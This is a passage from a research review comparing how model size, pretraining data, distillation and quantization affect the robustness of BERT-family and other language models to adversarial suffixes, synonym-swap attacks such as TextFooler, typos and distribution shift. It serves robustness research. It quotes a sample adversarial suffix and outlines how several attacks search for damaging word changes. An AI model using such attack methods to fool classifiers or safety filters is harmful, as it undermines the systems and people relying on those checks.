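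The attacks in the scaling study add words but leave every original word in place. In one example, the attack appends a string of unrelated words, beginning "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched", to an email about a failed computer schedule. The email is still not spam, and a reader can ignore the added words. These attacks are most similar to the irrelevant sentences and web addresses in AdvGLUE.

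A synonym swap removes evidence the classifier was using, whereas a suffix leaves that evidence in place and competes with it. The attacker also has far more freedom with a suffix. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token suffixes, while TextFooler is limited to at most 50 synonyms per word and has to preserve the meaning. The suffix also sits near the end of the text, where a left-to-right classifier usually makes its prediction.

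Typos differ again because they change how the tokenizer splits a word. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that changing one character disturbs the token sequence far more than dropping a whole word. Very different models declined along nearly the same curve as word-level noise increased, but they separated under character-level noise. A ranking of models by resistance to added tokens may therefore not hold for typos. Tao and colleagues also report that eight encoders with six kinds of pretraining responded differently to noise at first, but followed a common curve after brief additional contrastive training (which pulls the vectors of related texts together). Later training can thus remove differences that look like effects of pretraining.

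Suffix training did not protect against the same kind of tokens at the start of a text, so it probably would not protect against edits inside the text. The general finding about size may transfer better, since Howe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger language models were somewhat more robust to a word-substitution attack.

### Size under word swaps and typos

Google's compact versions of BERT allow a more direct test of word swaps. In *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) attacked several of them on an emotion recognition task. Their attack randomly samples which words to replace and what to replace them with, favouring damaging combinations, then restores any word it didn't need to change. It succeeded 99.9% of the time against BERT-Tiny, 98.4% against BERT-Small and 97.5% against BERT-Medium.

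Ni and colleagues conclude that robustness rises with size, but the attack was too strong to reveal much difference between models. The share of words it changed is slightly more informative. It rose from 5.7% for BERT-Tiny to 7.0% for BERT-Medium, so the larger model was a little harder to fool.

*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) draws the same conclusion from weaker evidence. After its word-level attack, BERT-Tiny's exact-match score was 11.8 and BERT-Large's was 14.3, but the comparison omits their scores before the attack. In Aspillaga and colleagues' tests, BERT-Large started from 82.5 on this kind of task, and a fall from there to 14.3 is a loss of 83%. BERT-Tiny would have had to start from about 68 to lose the same share, which is unlikely for a two-layer network. Measured by attack success rate, BERT-Large may well have been easier to attack. The published F1 scores are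 also lower than the exact-match scores, which should be impossible because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers.

Larger models seem to handle ordinary typos better. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, the small models in Google's Gemma family lost 9.9% of their score at a typo rate of 10%, while the large ones lost 3.7%. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* controlled for clean accuracy by giving each model only questions it had answered correctly without typos. The larger models still answered a larger share of their questions correctly once typos were added.

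The benefit of a larger model depends on how the text is changed, and may level off as size increases. *FLUKE* (2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on mathematical word problems and scored each model's instability as a percentage, where lower is better.

| Change | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capital letters | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Active to passive voice, or the reverse | 11 | 2 | 6 |
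| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the step to 70 billion parameters, and negation stayed difficult throughout.

Size may help more consistently with typos than with attacks because most of these typo tests don't search for the most damaging change. A larger model with fewer vulnerable words would resist random typos better, but an attacker would still need to find only one such word.

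### Shifted test data

Most experiments on pretraining data measure robustness to distribution shift by testing a model on texts from a different source than its fine-tuning data. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, did this with seven datasets. For example, they fine-tuned models on short film reviews by critics and tested them on long reviews by ordinary viewers.

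Tests of distribution shift evaluate a model on new texts, without altering any text or searching for the model's weaknesses. The new texts have no originals to compare them with, and they can be easier than the familiar ones. A model that does well on them copes with unfamiliar topics and styles on average, but it could still be very vulnerable to a well-chosen synonym.

The table shows how many points each model's score changed between familiar and new texts. The middle four rows come from a task in which models rate how similar two sentences are.

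| Fine-tuning texts → test texts | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews → long | −4.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Long film reviews → short | −4.3 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| Image captions → video captions | −2.3 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| Video captions → image captions | −6.6 | −7.1 | −4.6 |
| Headlines → news paraphrases | −17.1 | −24.7 | −15.8 |
| News paraphrases → headlines | −5.8 | −9.9 | −2.9 |
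| CNN → Daily Mail questions | −6.6 | −7.4 | +0.7 |
| Daily Mail → CNN questions | +3.6 | +4.3 | 0.0 |

BERT-Large lost at least as much as BERT-Base in the first seven rows, so the larger model did not narrow the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same in ALBERT. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) found no strong correlation between size and robustness to distribution shift within the BERT and GPT-2 families. It also found encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders equally robust when all answered by marking a span of the passage. This is slight evidence against the attention-pattern explanation, although the models were pretrained on different corpora.

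RoBERTa-Large lost less than BERT-Large in the same seven rows, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that its larger and more varied pretraining data helped. They argue against crediting the amount of text alone, because the GloVe word vectors come from about 840 billion tokens, far more than BERT's 3 billion, yet models built on them lost much more under shift. RoBERTa-Large had no lead in their tests on restaurant reviews. Averaged over twelve shifts between American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants, BERT-Base lost 0.8 points and both BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large lost 0.9.

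### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT is a six-layer student of BERT-Base. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that distillation can reduce robustness, largely because DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when moved from CNN to Daily Mail questions, while BERT-Base lost 6.6.

However, the Daily Mail questions seem to be harder for every BERT model, whatever its fine-tuning data. The effect of the shift is clearer when only the fine-tuning data changes and the test questions stay the same. On Daily Mail questions, DistilBERT scored 36.7 after fine-tuning on Daily Mail articles and 34.8 after fine-tuning on CNN articles, a loss of 1.9 points, while BERT-Base lost 1.5. On CNN questions, DistilBERT lost 1.1 points and BERT-Base lost 1.4, so the two models lost about the same on average. The inference task gives the conclusion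 some support, since DistilBERT lost 1.9 and 1.4 points on two new genres while BERT-Base gained 0.9 and lost 0.7. On restaurant reviews, DistilBERT did slightly better than BERT-Base.

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compressed BERT-Base in several ways, fine-tuned on MNLI and ran the TextFooler attack against each version three times. The success rates in the table are approximate because the clean accuracies come from GLUE's test server.

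| Model | Layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 12 | 84.5 | 8.1 | 90% |
| BERT cut to six layers and fine-tuned | 6 | 81.1 | 4.4 | 95% |
| The same, trained only to imitate the teacher | 6 | 81.1 | 6.2 | 92% |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4 | 5.9 | 93% |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 6 | 81.8 | 8.3 | 90% |

Distillation itself doesn't look harmful here. Halving the network made it easier to attack, but training it to imitate the full model recovered part of the lost robustness. BERT-of-Theseus, which gradually replaces the full model's layers with a smaller number of new ones during training, matched the full model's robustness with half the layers. The differences are small because TextFooler defeated all of these models on most texts.

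Rounding a model's numbers to lower precision, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged, had a much larger effect. When Xu and colleagues rounded the fine-tuned BERT-Base to 8-bit numbers, its accuracy under attack rose from 8.1% to 40.2%, while clean accuracy fell to 80.7%. They suggest that rounding acts as regularisation, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. Yet a BERT trained with the rounding already in place was only 6.8% accurate under attack. Another possibility is that rounding disrupts the small changes in confidence that guide TextFooler. Testing the rounded model on the adversarial texts made against the original would help to check this.

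### Models pretrained on controlled amounts of text

Pretraining the same kind of model on different amounts of text is a better way to study the effect of data than comparing RoBERTa with BERT. Warstadt and colleagues did this for *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), which examined when RoBERTa begins to prefer grammatical features to superficial ones. According to *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), the resulting 12 RoBERTa models, known as the MiniBERTas, were pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. All the text comes from Wikipedia and self-published books, so the kind of text stays the same. The control isn't perfect, because Warstadt and colleagues also varied model size and tried many training settings at each amount of text.

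Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested these models under distribution shift, using only those pretrained on at least 10 million words. A more accurate model usually does better on new texts too, so they compared models at equal accuracy on familiar texts by fine-tuning each one on many different amounts of labelled data and interpolating between the results. If two models both score 90% on familiar reviews, but one scores 85% on new reviews and the other 87%, accuracy on familiar reviews can't explain the second model's 2-point advantage.

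By this measure, more pretraining text improved average robustness on inference and sentiment but not on question answering. The same study compared BERT models of five sizes, from Tiny to Large. Greater size improved average robustness on sentiment but hardly affected it on inference or question answering. Larger models were less robust when moved from short film reviews to long ones, probably because they became more accurate on the short reviews without learning to handle longer texts.

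These results make the pretraining-data explanation more plausible, because more text of the same kind helped on two of the three tasks, but they don't directly measure robustness to synonym swaps or typos. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive attack on the MiniBERTas, although running one would take little compute. Going from 100 million to 1 billion words is a tenfold increase, like the increase in text volume from BERT to RoBERTa. If data explains RoBERTa's advantage, the attack success rate should fall with such an increase, particularly for rare synonyms. Testing the effect of text variety would require another set of models, pretrained on equal amounts of edited prose and web text.

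### What RoBERTa against BERT can show

RoBERTa's lead over BERT under many attacks can't be attributed to data alone, because its developers also changed the tokenizer and the training procedure. These other changes matter for clean accuracy, since the model Liu and colleagues trained at BERT-Large's size on the same 16GB of text as BERT greatly improved on BERT-Large's published results. Accuracy rose again when they trained on 160GB for the same 100,000 steps, and again when they extended training to 500,000 steps.

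The same stages could divide up the gap in robustness. If $r$ is a robustness score and the subscripts give the amount of text and the number of steps, then

$$r_{\text{RoBERTa}} - r_{\text{BERT}} = \big(r_{16,100\text{K}} - r_{\text{BERT}}\big) + \big(r_{160,100\text{K}} - r_{16,100\text{K}}\big) + \big(r_{160,500\text{K}} - r_{160,100\text{K}}\big)$$

The brackets contain, in order, the effects of the other design changes, the added text and longer training. Only the second is an effect of data, and it combines the amount of text with its variety, since the added text includes news and web pages. Liu and colleagues tested the model from each stage only on unaltered text. Attacking the intermediate models, or smaller models trained in the same stages, would show how much of RoBERTa's lead comes from each change.

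*EFSG* (2020) used an evolutionary search to build sentences, apparently to fool BERT-Base, and then tested other models on them. On a test of grammaticality, BERT-Large misclassified 84% of the sentences and RoBERTa-Base 48%. On paraphrase detection, the figures were 77% and 46%. RoBERTa-Base has little more than a third of BERT-Large's parameters, so its advantage can't come from size. Some of the advantage may come from how the sentences were chosen, because BERT-Large probably shares more weaknesses with BERT-Base than RoBERTa does.
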